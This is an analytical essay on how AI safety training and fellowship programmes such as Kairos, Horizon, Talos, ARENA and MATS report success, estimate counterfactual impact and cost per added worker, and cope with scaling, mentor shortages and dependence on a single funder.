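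The best evidence that experienced professionals lack knowledge of the field is in Jacob Brinton's *Lateral Workshop Applications*. More than 700 people applied to the workshop, and by far the most common failing was not having absorbed the field's priorities. The organisers interviewed nearly everyone who could explain those priorities clearly. Brinton thinks people learn them gradually from many sources, but that doing so needn't take very long.

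Some of these applicants may have understood the priorities and disagreed with them. Brinton advised people to look at neglected future risks, and said that many valid concerns about AI belong in neighbouring fields. A lawyer who has spent ten years on algorithmic discrimination could know a lot about AI and still fail this test. More reading would help the lawyer predict the organisers' answers, but the lawyer might still disagree with them.

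There is also good evidence that experienced professionals lack introductions to employers. In its advertisement for the panel *AI Safety Needs Generalists*, BlueDot calls the route into these jobs "largely informal" and says that people get them mainly through referrals and familiarity with the field. One of Linnik and Ismaili's interviewees likewise thought that senior outsiders needed somebody to connect them with employers. Jamie Harris, who leads CEA's courses, was surprised to read that employers urgently wanted senior people. His bootcamp had plenty of them, many interested in AI safety, and he asked Linnik and Ismaili to put him in touch with the employers. If he didn't know who was hiring, his participants probably didn't either.

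Professionals who are introduced to someone in the field can also learn things that a syllabus leaves out, such as why to avoid using chatbots for comments and job applications. During the online discussion, somebody gave the executive this advice after telling them that their comments read as if AI had written them. The executive explained that they found posting there intimidating and normally asked a chatbot to check their drafts, then said they would go back to reading without posting. Brinton found that applications written by language models consistently did worse.

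The two diagnoses probably apply to people at different stages. Most of the people Lateral rejected seem to have needed more knowledge, while the executive had already used most of the available courses and advice. Another person in the executive's position had taken four BlueDot courses, volunteered at a conference, and managed programmes and events, but was still looking for an operations job. CEA has found that people who have read little about effective altruism tend to gain more from its bootcamp, which also suggests that people gain less from courses as they learn more. A first course is therefore probably worth the 25 hours. Somebody who can already explain what people in the field worry about, and why, should probably spend the next 25 hours talking to them.

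Even then, an introduction may lead only to an interview, because employers are very wary of hiring the wrong person, especially for senior posts. They may need to see a candidate work, or hear from someone who has.

### The case for short workshops

Kairos says short, in-person workshops seem to be the best way it knows to move people who have already heard about AI safety into full-time work on it. It expected to run six workshops of about 30 people between June and November 2026, and is hiring a team to run more. The claim is plausible because workshops give participants both knowledge and introductions. Participants can also meet someone from their own profession who has made the move, which may reassure them more than anything they read.

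Kairos hasn't published figures that compare workshops with other programmes. When Kairos took over the Global Challenges Project, Topaz wrote that a workshop place cost about the same as a place on SPAR, and that the effect on participants was "within an order of magnitude" of SPAR's. Taken literally, that means a workshop could be anywhere from a tenth as effective as SPAR to ten times as effective. Kairos has run workshops since then and may have better data, but it was recruiting staff for them when it made the stronger claim.

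Lateral's announcement also includes testimonials that Asya Bergal of Coefficient Giving collected. In one, Ryan Kidd credits a workshop called Icecone with bringing him over from Australia and introducing him to the experts and funders who helped him expand MATS. Brinton thinks a retreat run by student groups got him into AI safety about three months earlier than he would have otherwise.

These stories come from people who stayed, and the announcement presents them as evidence about early-career participants. A student can change plans after an inspiring weekend much more easily than a parent with a mortgage. Kairos has also noticed that promising people now move into the field much faster, because they feel more urgency about AI. Some people who changed jobs after a workshop in 2026 might therefore have done so anyway.

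Lateral could provide better evidence. Its organisers turned away some strong candidates because they didn't have enough room. Comparing those candidates' jobs a year later with participants' jobs would be much more informative than further testimonials. The two groups weren't identical, though, because the organisers gave priority to people they thought they could help more.

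## What happens to participants afterwards

A training programme can report four success rates that are easy to confuse. The completion rate is the share of participants who finish, and the placement rate is the share who get a placement. The hiring rate is the share who get a job in the field afterwards, and the retention rate is the share who still work in the field some years later.

Suppose 40 people start a fellowship, 38 finish, all 38 get placements, 24 find jobs in the field within a year, and 16 still work in it three years later. The organisers could truthfully advertise a 100% placement rate, although only 40% of the people who started are still in the field.

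### Horizon's placement rate

In a January job advertisement, *Senior Program Associate (Accelerator & Fellowship)* (2026), the Horizon Institute for Public Service reported that all its fellows had found placements. By July, Horizon was giving the rate as "nearly 100%" in the call for applicants that Binghamton University republished. Either figure is impressive. Horizon evidently picks people whom Washington offices find useful and introduces them to the right hosts.

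But the placement rate is poor evidence about hiring, because Horizon pays the fellows' salaries. A host needs only a desk and some of a supervisor's time to accept a fellow, but to hire someone it needs a vacancy and a salary in its own budget, and has to prefer that person to all the other applicants.

Horizon has described its alumni's later careers in several ways. In *2026 Horizon Fellowship*, its call for the previous round, it reported that 100% of alumni had gone on to full-time policy and public service jobs or to graduate programmes. In its January job advertisement, it wrote that "a large majority" stayed in policy and public service careers. In its July call, it reported that over 90% had moved into full-time policy and government roles. These claims can all be true, because the 100% includes graduate students and some alumni may have taken policy jobs and later left them. But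 Horizon didn't give the number of alumni behind either 2026 figure or say how long after the fellowship it had checked. The jobs needn't involve AI either, because Horizon also trains biotechnology specialists.

The one outside assessment is Founders Pledge's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, a recommendation to donors written when Horizon had placed just over 50 fellows. It draws on interviews with several current and former fellows and with other people in US policy. All the fellows interviewed felt that Horizon had meaningfully influenced their decision to enter public service, and all planned to stay in it. Everyone who had finished the fellowship was still working in policy or public service. Founders Pledge still thought it was too early to judge the effect on careers with confidence, which seems right given how recently most former fellows had finished.

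### Two definitions of success at TechCongress

TechCongress publishes a much lower figure because it counts only fellows who became full-time congressional staff. *From Fellows to Staffers* (2025) reports that TechCongress had placed 130 fellows by December 2025 and that 35 of them (27%) had taken such jobs, including five from that year's cohort of 14. Congress itself pays for these jobs, so the count is a stricter test than a placement rate.

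TechCongress has also reported that two-thirds of its alumni work in the public sector or in "social impact", which can include nonprofits. Its success rate is therefore either 27% or about 67%, depending mostly on which jobs count. It's also unclear whether all 35 still work in Congress, because TechCongress describes them both as fellows who became staffers and as alumni who are "serving as staffers".

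Two of the five fellows whom Congress hired in 2025 have job descriptions that mention AI. One advises Senator Cynthia Lummis on AI, export controls and permits for data centres, and the other works for the Senate's homeland security committee. The other three cover subjects such as defence technology, telecommunications and trade, though AI will often come up in those jobs too.

### Talos and GovAI

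Talos Network reports that 58 of its 83 alumni from 2022 to 2025 (70%) moved into roles that contribute directly to advanced AI policy and safety. This is more informative than Horizon's percentages because it includes the number of alumni. However, *Do AI safety talent programmes work?* points out that the figure appears only in an appeal for donations. Talos doesn't explain how it counted these moves, or whether a further fellowship qualifies as a role.

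Chris Clay's *Where do AI safety fellows go* analysed 647 profiles of people from nine fellowships and found that 12 of the 62 from Talos had gone on to another fellowship. If Talos counted a similar share of its alumni as successes because they had gone on to another fellowship, and none of them had found a job since, its hiring rate would be closer to half than to 70%.

Talos calls its record "independently validated" because it came second in 80,000 Hours' survey of employers. The ranking shows that employers think well of Talos, which matters to fellows looking for work, but the survey didn't check the figure of 58.

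The most useful numbers for GovAI also come from Clay, who found 118 of its fellows. Twelve did another fellowship afterwards. Most GovAI fellows in the period Clay covered did research, so these figures can't show how well the Applied Track prepares people for other work.

Clay quickly estimated, using AI tools and personal judgement, that about 80% of alumni across the nine fellowships still work in AI safety, and advises treating the figure as a rough indication. It covers only people who mention their fellowship on LinkedIn, whom Clay estimates at a third to a half of all alumni, and people who have left the field have less reason to mention it. If everyone missing from the data had left, the true share would be between 27% and 40%, and if they had all stayed, it would be 90% or more. Neither extreme is likely. Zurek, in *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, doubts that the true share is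 much above 80% and sees several reasons why it could be lower, especially for short or remote programmes.

For comparison, MATS, which trains researchers, reports that 75% of its pre-2026 alumni now work on making AI safe, transparent or secure. Zurek cites an earlier MATS figure of 80% for people who took part before 2025, but that was the share who "went on to work" in the field. An outsider can't tell whether the newer figure is lower because some of those people have since left or because more recent alumni are still looking for jobs.

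### Results from shorter programmes

ARENA's results show that an accurate hiring rate can still mislead. In the round that ended in June 2026, 26 of the 27 people who started also finished. On the last day, six of the 26 (23%) had full-time AI safety jobs due to start within four months, but ARENA disclosed that all six had their offers before the course began.

Six more participants were going through a hiring process, two of them as a direct result of being at ARENA or LISA. In ARENA's previous round, four of 29 participants were in hiring processes, one because of the course. These figures come from surveys on the last day, when hardly anyone has had time to apply for a job. Asking the same people again six months later would reveal far more about what they went on to do.

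BlueDot reports that 25% of its graduates "land impactful roles within six months". Thomas-Walters found no definition of an impactful role, no number of graduates and no method behind the figure. The figure can't mean that a quarter of everyone BlueDot has trained found work in AI safety, because that would be 3,000 people, about the size of the whole field by some estimates. BlueDot may be counting jobs in other fields, or only the graduates of certain courses or those who answered a survey.

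Kairos used a much stricter count and found around 80 people who had gone into full-time jobs at core AI safety organisations after taking part in its programmes. An AI agent searched for everyone in the programme records, then staff checked each match by hand and decided whether the employer met a fairly high standard. Kairos calls the count conservative, and it probably is, since the search would miss people with little online presence.

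This review found around 80 successes, which Thomas-Walters mistakenly describes as the number of people it looked at. Kairos hasn't published how many people it searched for. One round of SPAR alone had well over 500 places, so the share of participants who succeeded is probably low, though many are still students and couldn't have taken a full-time job yet. Most of the 80 presumably came through programmes for researchers and student organisers, which are older and larger than Generator.

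There are no published hiring results for Generator's first cohort. Kairos calls the cohort successful in an advertisement for someone to lead the next one, but gives no figures. The organisers gave residents a year to find jobs, so the time to check is August 2027. They will also need to publish how many of the 27 residents were looking for jobs, because some may have returned to university or started organisations.

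| Programme | Result | Out of | Date | How it was counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon, placement | Nearly 100% | Not given | July 2026 | Not explained |
| Horizon, hiring | Over 90% | Not given | July 2026 | Not explained |
| TechCongress, hiring by Congress | 35 (27%) | 130 fellows | December 2025 | TechCongress's own tally |
| Talos, relevant roles | 58 (70%) | 83 alumni | 2022–2025 | Not explained |
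| GovAI, Talos and seven others, retention | About 80% | 647 profiles | Not given | LinkedIn, AI tools and judgement |
| ARENA, completion | 26 (96%) | 27 participants | June 2026 | Attendance |
| ARENA, confirmed jobs | 6 (23%) | 26 participants | June 2026 | Survey on the last day |
| BlueDot, "impactful roles" | 25% | Not given | Within 6 months | Not explained |
| Kairos, full-time jobs | About 80 people | Not given | 2026 | Automated search, checked by hand |
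| Generator, hiring | None published | 27 residents | – | – |
| MATS, retention (research comparison) | 75% | Not given | 2026 | Not explained |

### What would have happened anyway

Even a perfect hiring rate wouldn't show how much a programme had achieved. A fellowship that accepts one applicant in a hundred selects unusually capable and determined people, many of whom would have found a job without it. ARENA's six participants with offers are a clear case, but usually nobody can tell what would have happened without the programme.

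Thomas-Walters, an evaluation specialist who is new to AI safety, divides the counterfactual effect into two questions: whether the person would have got the job without the programme, and whether the employer would otherwise have hired someone just as good. If the answer to either is yes, the programme has not added to the field, even if it changed who got the job. A commenter on Talos's appeal asked almost the same thing, whether Talos fellows do more to reduce the risk from AI than the people employers would have hired instead.

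In one MATS survey, 30% of alumni said they would have taken part without any stipend. People this committed might well have got into AI safety by another route, although many would still have needed the mentor or the introductions.

Ryan Kidd of MATS replied that the programme mainly tries to get people into the field faster, and deliberately chooses the strongest applicants so that it can help them succeed. This aim is reasonable, since Kairos now thinks that its most promising participants start having an effect within five to nine months, and a year's delay could matter a great deal if advanced AI is close. But measuring whether the programme speeds people up also requires a comparison between how long fellows took to get their first job and how long similar people took without the fellowship.

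Counting jobs would leave out other benefits. Commenters mentioned that a competitive fellowship saves employers some of the work of assessing candidates, and that fellows meet people they later start organisations with. A programme might also move someone from a job they do adequately to one they do very well.

### Ways to measure the difference

The easiest method is to survey participants before and after. ARENA does this. Over its June course, participants' average rating of their own ability to test language models rose from 3.7 to 7.3 out of 10. To check the starting scores, ARENA asked participants at the end how accurately they had rated themselves five weeks earlier. Most thought their ratings had been about right, but a sizeable minority thought they had underestimated themselves.

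This is fairly good evidence that people learned something, but it doesn't show that they got jobs because of it. Kairos also surveys participants before and after its programmes, and says the results support its belief that it was mainly responsible for a large fraction of the 80 jobs. It adds that many of the 80 had taken part only in Kairos programmes. That rules out rival programmes as the explanation for them, but a motivated student might still have found another way in.

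Programmes can also ask alumni directly. In a MATS survey with a response rate of 46%, 78% of respondents said that their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without MATS. Combining two such different answers makes the result hard to use. MATS treats the results of a later survey of 123 alumni as an upper bound on its effect, because successful and enthusiastic alumni are more likely to reply.

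Thomas-Walters recommends comparing the people a programme narrowly accepted with those it narrowly rejected. Since selection is imprecise near the cut-off, the two groups should be similar. A researcher would use old application scores to identify the people just above and just below the cut-off, then look up who was working full-time in AI safety 18 months after the decision. Much of that information is public, so the study wouldn't depend on rejected applicants answering a survey. The organisers should publish their definition of success before anyone sees the results, so that they can't choose a flattering one afterwards.

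None of the 17 programmes in Thomas-Walters's audit has published a comparison like this. ML4Good wasn't in the audit but responded by publishing its own impact assessment, including a survey response rate and a full cost per outcome. It hasn't yet followed up rejected applicants but aims to for its next cohort.

Comparing fellows with narrowly rejected applicants is difficult, partly because someone Talos rejects may get into GovAI. A researcher would then be comparing two fellowships instead of a fellowship with nothing. Cohorts are also small. If 70% of 37 fellows and 40% of 37 near-misses had jobs, the difference would be 30 percentage points, with a usual 95% confidence interval of about 8 to 52. Several programmes would have to pool their data to get a usable answer, which would describe the group and not any single programme.

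An ML4Good staff member raised a different objection, that the three best participants in a cohort of 15 may achieve more than the other 12 together, and a study of people near the cut-off would leave those three out. Thomas-Walters answered that the best applicants are also the most likely to succeed without help. Both points could be true. If a top participant's work is valuable enough, even a small improvement in their chances of success could justify a programme, but small improvements are the hardest to detect.

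A lottery would give the cleanest comparison. A programme with ten places left and 20 applicants of about equal merit could draw names, then follow all 20. One commenter on the audit thought it harsh to turn away a top applicant at random, while another argued that the present ranking is largely noise and that a programme could announce the lottery in advance. It could also give applicants who weren't drawn a certificate stating that they had been good enough to get in.

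Kidd opposed a lottery for MATS because its mentors are volunteers who choose their own fellows, results would take 6 to 18 months, and he expects human-level AI within a few years. These are good reasons not to assign fellows to mentors at random, but weaker reasons not to draw lots among applicants whom a mentor considers equal. They don't apply to the near-miss study, which uses decisions that programmes have already made. None of the 17 programmes has published results from a lottery.

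All these methods compare participants with other applicants, so they can't show whether an employer would have found someone equally good. That requires asking the employer. Thomas-Walters suggests asking hiring managers who the other finalists were and what they would have done if the successful candidate hadn't applied. 80,000 Hours came close to this in its recruiting work, reporting 15 cases in which an organisation hired someone it wasn't otherwise considering.

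### What an additional worker costs

The counterfactual effect also determines how good value a programme is. Conrad, in *Talos Network needs your support in 2025*, put the organisation's annual budget at about $2.9 million for 35 to 40 new fellows. That is roughly $77,000 per fellow, but some fellows won't get jobs in the field and some would have got them anyway. The cost of each additional worker is:

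Cost per additional worker = C / (N × (p1 − p0))

C is the total cost, N is the number of fellows, p1 is the share who get jobs after the programme, and p0 is the share who would have got them without it. If there are 37 fellows, p1 is 0.70 and p0 is 0.40, the programme adds about 11.1 workers. At a total cost of $2.9 million, that is about $260,000 per added worker.

Both shares are assumptions. The 0.70 matches Talos's reported result for earlier cohorts, but there is no evidence for the 0.40, and the answer depends heavily on it:

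| Assumed share hired without the programme (p0) | Additional workers | Cost of each |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 22.2 | $131,000 |
| 0.20 | 18.5 | $157,000 |
| 0.40 | 11.1 | $261,000 |
| 0.50 | 7.4 | $392,000 |
| 0.60 | 3.7 | $784,000 |
| 0.65 | 1.9 | $1,568,000 |

As p0 approaches 0.70, the cost rises without limit. A very selective programme can therefore have an excellent hiring rate and still be an expensive way to enlarge the field. Talos's 70% alone isn't enough to tell whether Talos belongs in the top row or the bottom one.

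The formula also assumes that the fellows' employers would otherwise have hired nobody. If half the jobs would have gone to someone just as good, the $261,000 doubles to $522,000. On the other hand, the formula leaves out any fellow who would have found the same job a year later, although the field has gained a year of that person's work.

The $2.9 million was also meant to pay for work beyond the existing fellowship, such as hiring a chief executive and starting a new stream. Talos's 2026 plans look cheaper, at €2.5 million for about 50 people, or €50,000 each. With the same assumed shares, that would be about €167,000 per additional worker.

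The marginal cost is lower still. Conrad estimated that $18,000 would pay for one more placement for a fellow whom Talos had already recruited and trained. If we also assume that a placement raises the fellow's chance of getting a job by 20 percentage points, each additional worker costs $90,000. This marginal figure is useful to a donor deciding whether to fund extra placements, but a donor deciding whether Talos should exist needs the full cost.

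Horizon costs more per person. Salary, benefits and professional development for a 12-month fellow will come to $150,000 in 2027, excluding staff, training and relocation. If Horizon also raised the share hired by 30 points, each additional worker would cost at least $500,000. But that money also buys a year of specialist work for a congressional office, agency or think tank, which would be valuable even if every fellow left policy afterwards. ARENA and BlueDot provide nothing comparable during their courses, so comparing programmes by cost per additional worker understates the value of placement programmes.

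## Enlarging a programme

A larger cohort can lower the cost per person, because a programme needs only one curriculum and one application form however many people it takes. How much this helps depends on the marginal cost, v. If F is the fixed cost and n is the number of participants, then:

Average cost per participant = F/n + v

As n rises, F/n shrinks towards zero, but v stays the same.

Suppose a remote, part-time programme and a housed residency each have fixed costs of $300,000. Each additional remote participant costs $500, and each additional resident costs $30,000 in stipend, housing, travel and desk space. These numbers are invented, but $30,000 is realistic. Generator's stipend alone was about $15,000 a person over eleven weeks, and MATS (2026) offered each autumn fellow about $30,000 in stipend and computing over ten weeks, not counting housing, meals and travel.

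| Participants | Remote, average | Remote, total | Residency, average | Residency, total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | $10,500 | $315,000 | $40,000 | $1.2 million |
| 300 | $1,500 | $450,000 | $31,000 | $9.3 million |

Growing tenfold costs the remote programme another $135,000 and the residency another $8.1 million.

### What runs out first

A programme can run short of mentors before it runs short of money, and it can take only as many people as its mentors can supervise. A residency with 12 mentors who can take two people each has room for 24, even if it has 30 desks and 40 suitable applicants. Paying for ten more desks would not enlarge the cohort, but recruiting three more mentors would let the residency fill its six empty desks.

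According to Kairos's 2026 job advertisement *Head of SPAR*, SPAR has more than 400 participants and more than 130 mentors in each round, or about three participants per mentor. At that ratio, 500 participants would need over 160 mentors. SPAR could instead ask each mentor to take four people, but mentors can give as little as two hours a week. For a mentor who gives two hours, a fourth participant would cut the time for each person from 40 minutes to 30.

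Remote programmes are easier to enlarge because they can use mentors in any city and don't need bedrooms or desks. A residency has to find housing for everyone in the same few weeks, usually in an expensive city, and in a busy workspace its residents take desks that researchers could use.

The formula is too simple because staff limit the size of both kinds of programme. Two people might manage 30 or 60 participants but not 500, so F jumps whenever the programme has to hire. The number of suitable applicants and the number of jobs available afterwards don't depend much on whether the training is remote.

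### How Kairos grew with three employees

Kairos started in mid-2024 and chose programmes with a low marginal cost. In its profile on Idealist, a listings site for nonprofits, it described its small team as "a feature, not a bug", because a few people could decide quickly. By January 2026 it had only three employees. A few months earlier, it had advertised for a part-time contractor, at $25 to $45 an hour for at least seven hours a week, to help with SPAR's workshops, meet participants and organise its Demo Day.

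Its other main programme, the Pathfinder Fellowship, supports students who run AI safety groups at universities. Open Philanthropy used to fund most of these groups itself but handed this work to Kairos, partly because it thought organisers needed more active support than it had given them. According to Kairos's *Introducing the Pathfinder Fellowship*, each group gets $500 to start with, then a longer-term budget for things like meals and room bookings, which the organisers draft with their mentor's help. Mentors are experienced organisers who have regular calls with the students. Some graduate students can get a stipend, but most of the money goes on group expenses.

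Recruiting mentors takes little staff time. According to Kairos's *Apply to be a mentor for Pathfinder (Fall '26)!* (2026), the application takes 30 to 45 minutes, and Kairos makes most decisions without a call. Pathfinder has grown from 15 organisers a semester to over 100. SPAR has grown fivefold since Kairos took it over, and Kairos expected well over 500 participants in the latest round.

There is some evidence that university groups are worth supporting. *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, by Asya Bergal, reports a 2023 survey of 329 people who worked on catastrophic risks or seemed likely to. Respondents listed the four things that had most influenced their careers, and 25% named a university group, more than named anything else. Bergal works on the team at Coefficient Giving that funds such groups, and the survey was partly meant to evaluate the team's own grants. It also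 left out people who joined a group and then went into something unrelated, so it can't show how often a group changes anyone's career. Still, the results make it plausible that a cheap student group sometimes has a large effect.

### Why Kairos changed its strategy

In February 2026 Kairos decided to hire many more people and start more projects. It had 12 employees by late summer and aimed for 18 by the end of the year. Coefficient Giving then gave it $50 million for two years. By comparison, Open Philanthropy's *Kairos Project AI Safety University Group Support* records an early grant of $886,285.

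Kairos made the change partly because SPAR had outgrown its staff. Most of the team helped with SPAR alongside other work, and participants and less experienced mentors needed more help than three people could give. Kairos now wants each main programme to have its own team, supported by a separate operations team. It has also decided to put less effort into keeping SPAR's variable costs, such as computing, low, and is considering stipends for mentors and participants. Paying 500 participants $1,000 each would add $500,000 to every round and make SPAR's cost structure a little more like the residency's in the table.

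Hiring research managers makes sense if good participants are scarcer than money. Suppose SPAR hired five for a total of $750,000 for a round of 500 people, and a donor valued each additional worker in the field at $100,000. The managers would pay for themselves if eight more people, or 1.6% of the round, got jobs in the field because of them. Nobody has measured whether research managers have that effect, though the effect required is small.

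Before Kairos arrived at its estimate of five to nine months, it thought that even its best participants would take one to three years to have an effect, which would be too slow if transformative AI arrived soon. It has since seen more of them take big risks, such as dropping out of university or leaving a well-paid job. This and the rise in applications persuaded Kairos that growth was worthwhile.

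The estimate covers only the most promising people, perhaps the top tenth of SPAR and the top 30% of Pathfinder. Those people would probably have got in when the programmes were smaller. The extra participants in a larger round are likely to be slower or less successful, so the results of the top tenth are a better reason to support those people well than to admit another hundred.

Support for university groups will also become much more expensive. Kairos's *Head of Groups* (2026) gives a budget of $9.5 million over two years for a network of nearly 100 groups, or almost $50,000 per group per year. Kairos is considering full-time organisers who would each serve several universities, residencies for the best student organisers, and new groups at strong universities that don't have one.

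### Training takes the people who are scarce

These teams need experienced leaders as well as money. Kairos wants the head of SPAR to have run a similar programme and to know the field well. It expects the best candidates for head of groups to have organised a university group, run a programme for organisers or worked closely with them. In *AI safety's biggest talent gap isn't researchers*, Kairos and Constellation described such people as the hardest to find. A programme that trains generalists therefore begins by taking several experienced ones away from other work.

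Kairos's *Head of Talent Operations* describes a job leading the organisation's own hiring and placing its alumni in jobs, ideally starting by the end of July 2026. Kairos had seven employees, wanted about 20, and had no dedicated recruiter. The job was still open when Kairos announced the $50 million. One slow search isn't strong evidence, and Kairos may have been choosy, but the lack of a recruiter also makes the other nine vacancies harder to fill.

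Kairos benefited from the same shortage when it took over the Global Challenges Project, whose previous leaders had, in Kairos's words, "accepted other opportunities". Constellation was looking for a chief executive in the year it launched Generator. After the first cohort, Effective Altruism's *Opportunities Board* (2026) listed a vacancy for a head of Generator, who would run each round from recruiting to job placement and would therefore need the skills that the programme was meant to teach.

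Taking experienced people out of other jobs can still be worthwhile. Suppose a residency uses three full-time staff for a year, plus 20 mentors who each give two hours a week for eleven weeks. The mentors' time is about a fifth of a person-year, so the whole programme uses roughly 3.2 person-years. If it brings six people into the field who would otherwise have stayed out, together they will have worked that many person-years in a little over six months. But the programme uses experienced managers' time and produces beginners, who can't run the next residency on their own and need someone to manage them in the meantime.

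Some trainees start running programmes quickly. Harry Waterman, a Generator resident, recruited mentors for SPAR's new generalist category, which Roman Ross helped set up. Vy Tran worked on a possible Kairos programme that would place experienced organisers full-time with university groups. This creates new trainers within months, though they are inexperienced.

Student groups can lose people in the same way. A member of the Generator team wrote in April that its outreach had concentrated on organisers of AI safety and effective altruism groups. Helena Tran, who ran the residency for Constellation, had previously founded an AI safety group. If Generator hires or places a university's best organiser, the organiser's group needs a new leader, and groups also lose students to graduation every year. Pathfinder therefore has to keep training replacements just to maintain the groups it already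 has.

Bergal proposes that some researchers and policy staff change jobs. She thinks many of the people now joining organisations such as Apollo Research, METR and GovAI could found a training organisation or help set its early strategy, and would achieve more that way. Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research was less sure how many of them could do this, but thought that those who could should seriously consider it.

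People may hesitate to go into field-building because it doesn't look like a secure career. One commenter suggested that Coefficient Giving insure selected people by promising them $2,000 to $5,000 a month for up to five years if they tried field-building, failed and couldn't find another decent job. The commenter expected most of them to find work within a few months, so the scheme would cost little. It wouldn't help a research team that lost a colleague to field-building.

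Part-time work causes less disruption. Stanford students started MATS while studying full-time, and Shlegeris encourages Redwood's researchers to spend some of their time training others. A remote programme like SPAR depends on part-time work, which is another reason it could grow faster than a residency.

### Growing too fast

In the first warning under Kairos's announcement, a commenter advised it to be ready to fire people if it grew too quickly, because that would be better than having an organisation it couldn't steer. Kairos had quadrupled its staff to 12 in about eight months, so at least nine of them had joined in that time. It was also running ten hiring searches at once. New employees can't easily teach each other how things work, and the few longer-serving employees who can teach them also interview candidates.

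Kairos's job advertisements describe a paid take-home task, an interview, reference checks and a paid work trial of about three days before an offer. In the announcement, Kairos also promises to invest in its governance. These precautions do not guarantee that it will recognise a bad hire quickly or act on it, and a three-day trial gives little idea of how someone will manage a team.

Another commenter worried that Kairos was trying too many new things. It had begun with university groups and SPAR, and was now adding or expanding Generator, workshops, an incubator, a talent operations team and a special projects team. Kairos has 12 employees, fewer than two for each of these. Dedicated teams partly address this worry, since each will have someone who thinks about only one programme, but until Kairos fills the posts, the same few people have to cover everything.

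The commenter also suspected that Kairos was overestimating how clear success would be in each of these areas, which seems a fair worry. SPAR can count how many participants get research jobs, though this is an imperfect measure. A special projects team that runs an event one month and gives out grants the next has no obvious equivalent, and it may take years to tell whether an incubator's organisations were worth starting. Kairos says it will change its plans when the assumptions behind them fail. It would be easier to hold Kairos to that if it published, for each new team, a result that would lead it to stop that team's work.

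*AI safety undervalues founders* dismisses the fear that rapid growth will dilute the quality of the field, arguing that research funders and later programmes such as ARENA and MATS can keep their standards high. That protects the later programmes from weak applicants only if they select well, and they have to read many more applications. It helps even less with generalists, who have hardly any later programmes to apply to.

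### Whether the training helps AI companies

The objection that drew the most detailed reply came from a commenter who asked how Kairos would stop its graduates from helping AI companies move faster. Better safety research can make a model easier to control and therefore easier to sell. If the world mainly needs political action to slow AI down, more safety researchers could make things worse.

Someone who runs a university AI safety group, but doesn't work for Kairos, replied that Kairos selects for people who care about the risks and encourages them to think about questions such as whether to work at an AI company at all. They added that it also trains people for policy work. They also argued that because far fewer people work on safety than on capabilities (making AI more powerful), accidentally training one capabilities worker for every safety worker would probably still be worthwhile.

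An example from the comments on Bergal's article illustrates this last argument. Suppose 10,000 people work on capabilities and 1,000 on safety, and a programme adds 500 to each group. The ratio falls from 10:1 to 7:1. Someone from MATS thought a programme could break even with as many as 100 capabilities researchers for every safety researcher, and reported that about eight MATS alumni work in safety for every one in capabilities.

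The original commenter wasn't persuaded, and had a point. Suppose companies need one safety researcher for every nine capabilities researchers before they can release a product, and can easily hire the nine because salaries are high. Then each new safety researcher lets the companies go faster, even as the ratio of safety to capabilities researchers looks better. The disagreement is about whether safety research mainly competes with capabilities research or mainly makes it usable, which can't be determined by counting alumni.

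Past efforts to draw people into the field are just as hard to judge. In the discussion of *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, one commenter counted the founding of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic among the results of those efforts, which would make them look harmful. Bergal replied that anyone who blames the efforts for the companies should also credit them with the movement concerned about AI risk, without which the world would face the same risks more blindly. She also expects new programmes to speed AI up much less than earlier ones did, because so many other people now work on it. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, found it plausible but not obvious that the overall effect had been bad. He would judge programmes by whether they lead people towards jobs that reward building more powerful AI or towards helping others understand the situation.

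The objection is weaker against Generator than against SPAR by that test. A resident who works on AI policy or organises a conference does little to make a model more powerful, but one who later runs a research fellowship shares responsibility for where its researchers go on to work. The commenter wanted a serious programme to encourage people to leave jobs where they were making things worse, and doubted that the field had a good record of doing so.

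### Depending on one funder

Coefficient Giving's grant lets Kairos promise staff two years of work, which is more security than most nonprofits have. It also leaves Kairos exposed if the funder changes its priorities. Kairos thanks Coefficient Giving for "substantially shaping the strategy underlying our new plans", so if Bergal's team is wrong about which programmes work, Kairos may be less likely to notice.

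Other organisations might not be able to step in, because many have the same funder. Coefficient Giving also supports MATS, BlueDot, Constellation, 80,000 Hours and many student groups, as well as many of the nonprofits that hire their graduates. A cut in its funding could therefore both close training programmes and remove jobs for the people they had trained.

AI safety funding is becoming somewhat less concentrated. The estimates in *AI safety funder bulletin* imply that Coefficient Giving supplied about 70% of the listed donors' AI safety money in 2025 and will supply about 55% in 2026. Its own giving is expected to rise from $400 million to $1 billion, but Longview Philanthropy and the OpenAI Foundation are growing faster. These estimates are rough guesses and may count some grants twice. Muehlhauser still describes money from other funders as scarcer for organisations that want to diversify.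 One commenter on Bergal's article expected much more money to come from Anthropic's donors, which would reduce the dependence on Coefficient Giving but tie training programmes more closely to an AI company.

### Enough jobs at the end

Larger programmes also need more employers. For 2026, Kairos and Constellation estimated a few hundred non-research workers and about 300 non-research fellows. If there are 400 workers and a tenth of them leave each year, the number of jobs would have to grow by 65% in a year to employ all 300 fellows. With growth of 25%, there would be about 140 openings, and experienced people from other fields would fill some of those.

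The real mismatch is probably smaller, because the 300 include Pathfinder fellows, most of whom are students, and Kairos says the vast majority of them still want to become researchers. Enlarging Pathfinder therefore adds far more non-research fellows than people who want non-research jobs. But those students will compete for research posts with the far larger number of research fellows. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* warns that much of the published information about the job market is outdated or unreliable, so nobody can say exactly how many openings there are.

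Demand could also fall suddenly, because many openings exist only while organisations are growing. An organisation that grows from 20 employees to 30 in a year, and loses two people, hires 12. If it stops growing the next year and loses three people, it hires only three. A training programme that chose its participants during the first year could easily be looking for jobs for them in the second.

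## Opening a programme in another city or country

A programme that has run out of mentors, desks or suitable applicants in one city can look for more in another. Its organisers can reuse the curriculum, application form and work test at almost no cost, but they have to find new mentors and employers, arrange a legal entity to run the programme, and learn how the new country's government works.

### What copies and what doesn't

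Teaching material is the easiest thing to share. CeSIA, a French AI safety organisation, says its textbook, the *AI Safety Atlas*, was used in ML4Good's first bootcamps in Canada and Asia and in eight-week courses taught by groups in Hungary and India.

The selection process can also be reused in a new location with few changes. GovAI looks for the same four qualities in Washington and London, and puts applicants through the same stages. A test for operations staff would need more editing, because payroll, contracts and charity law differ between countries.

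Mentors are harder to replace, though video calls help. Remote mentoring suits research better than operations. A mentor in Boston can comment on a paper written in Cape Town almost as easily as on one written next door, but would learn much less about a fellow running a conference in Cape Town, because they wouldn't see what the fellow did when a speaker missed a flight.

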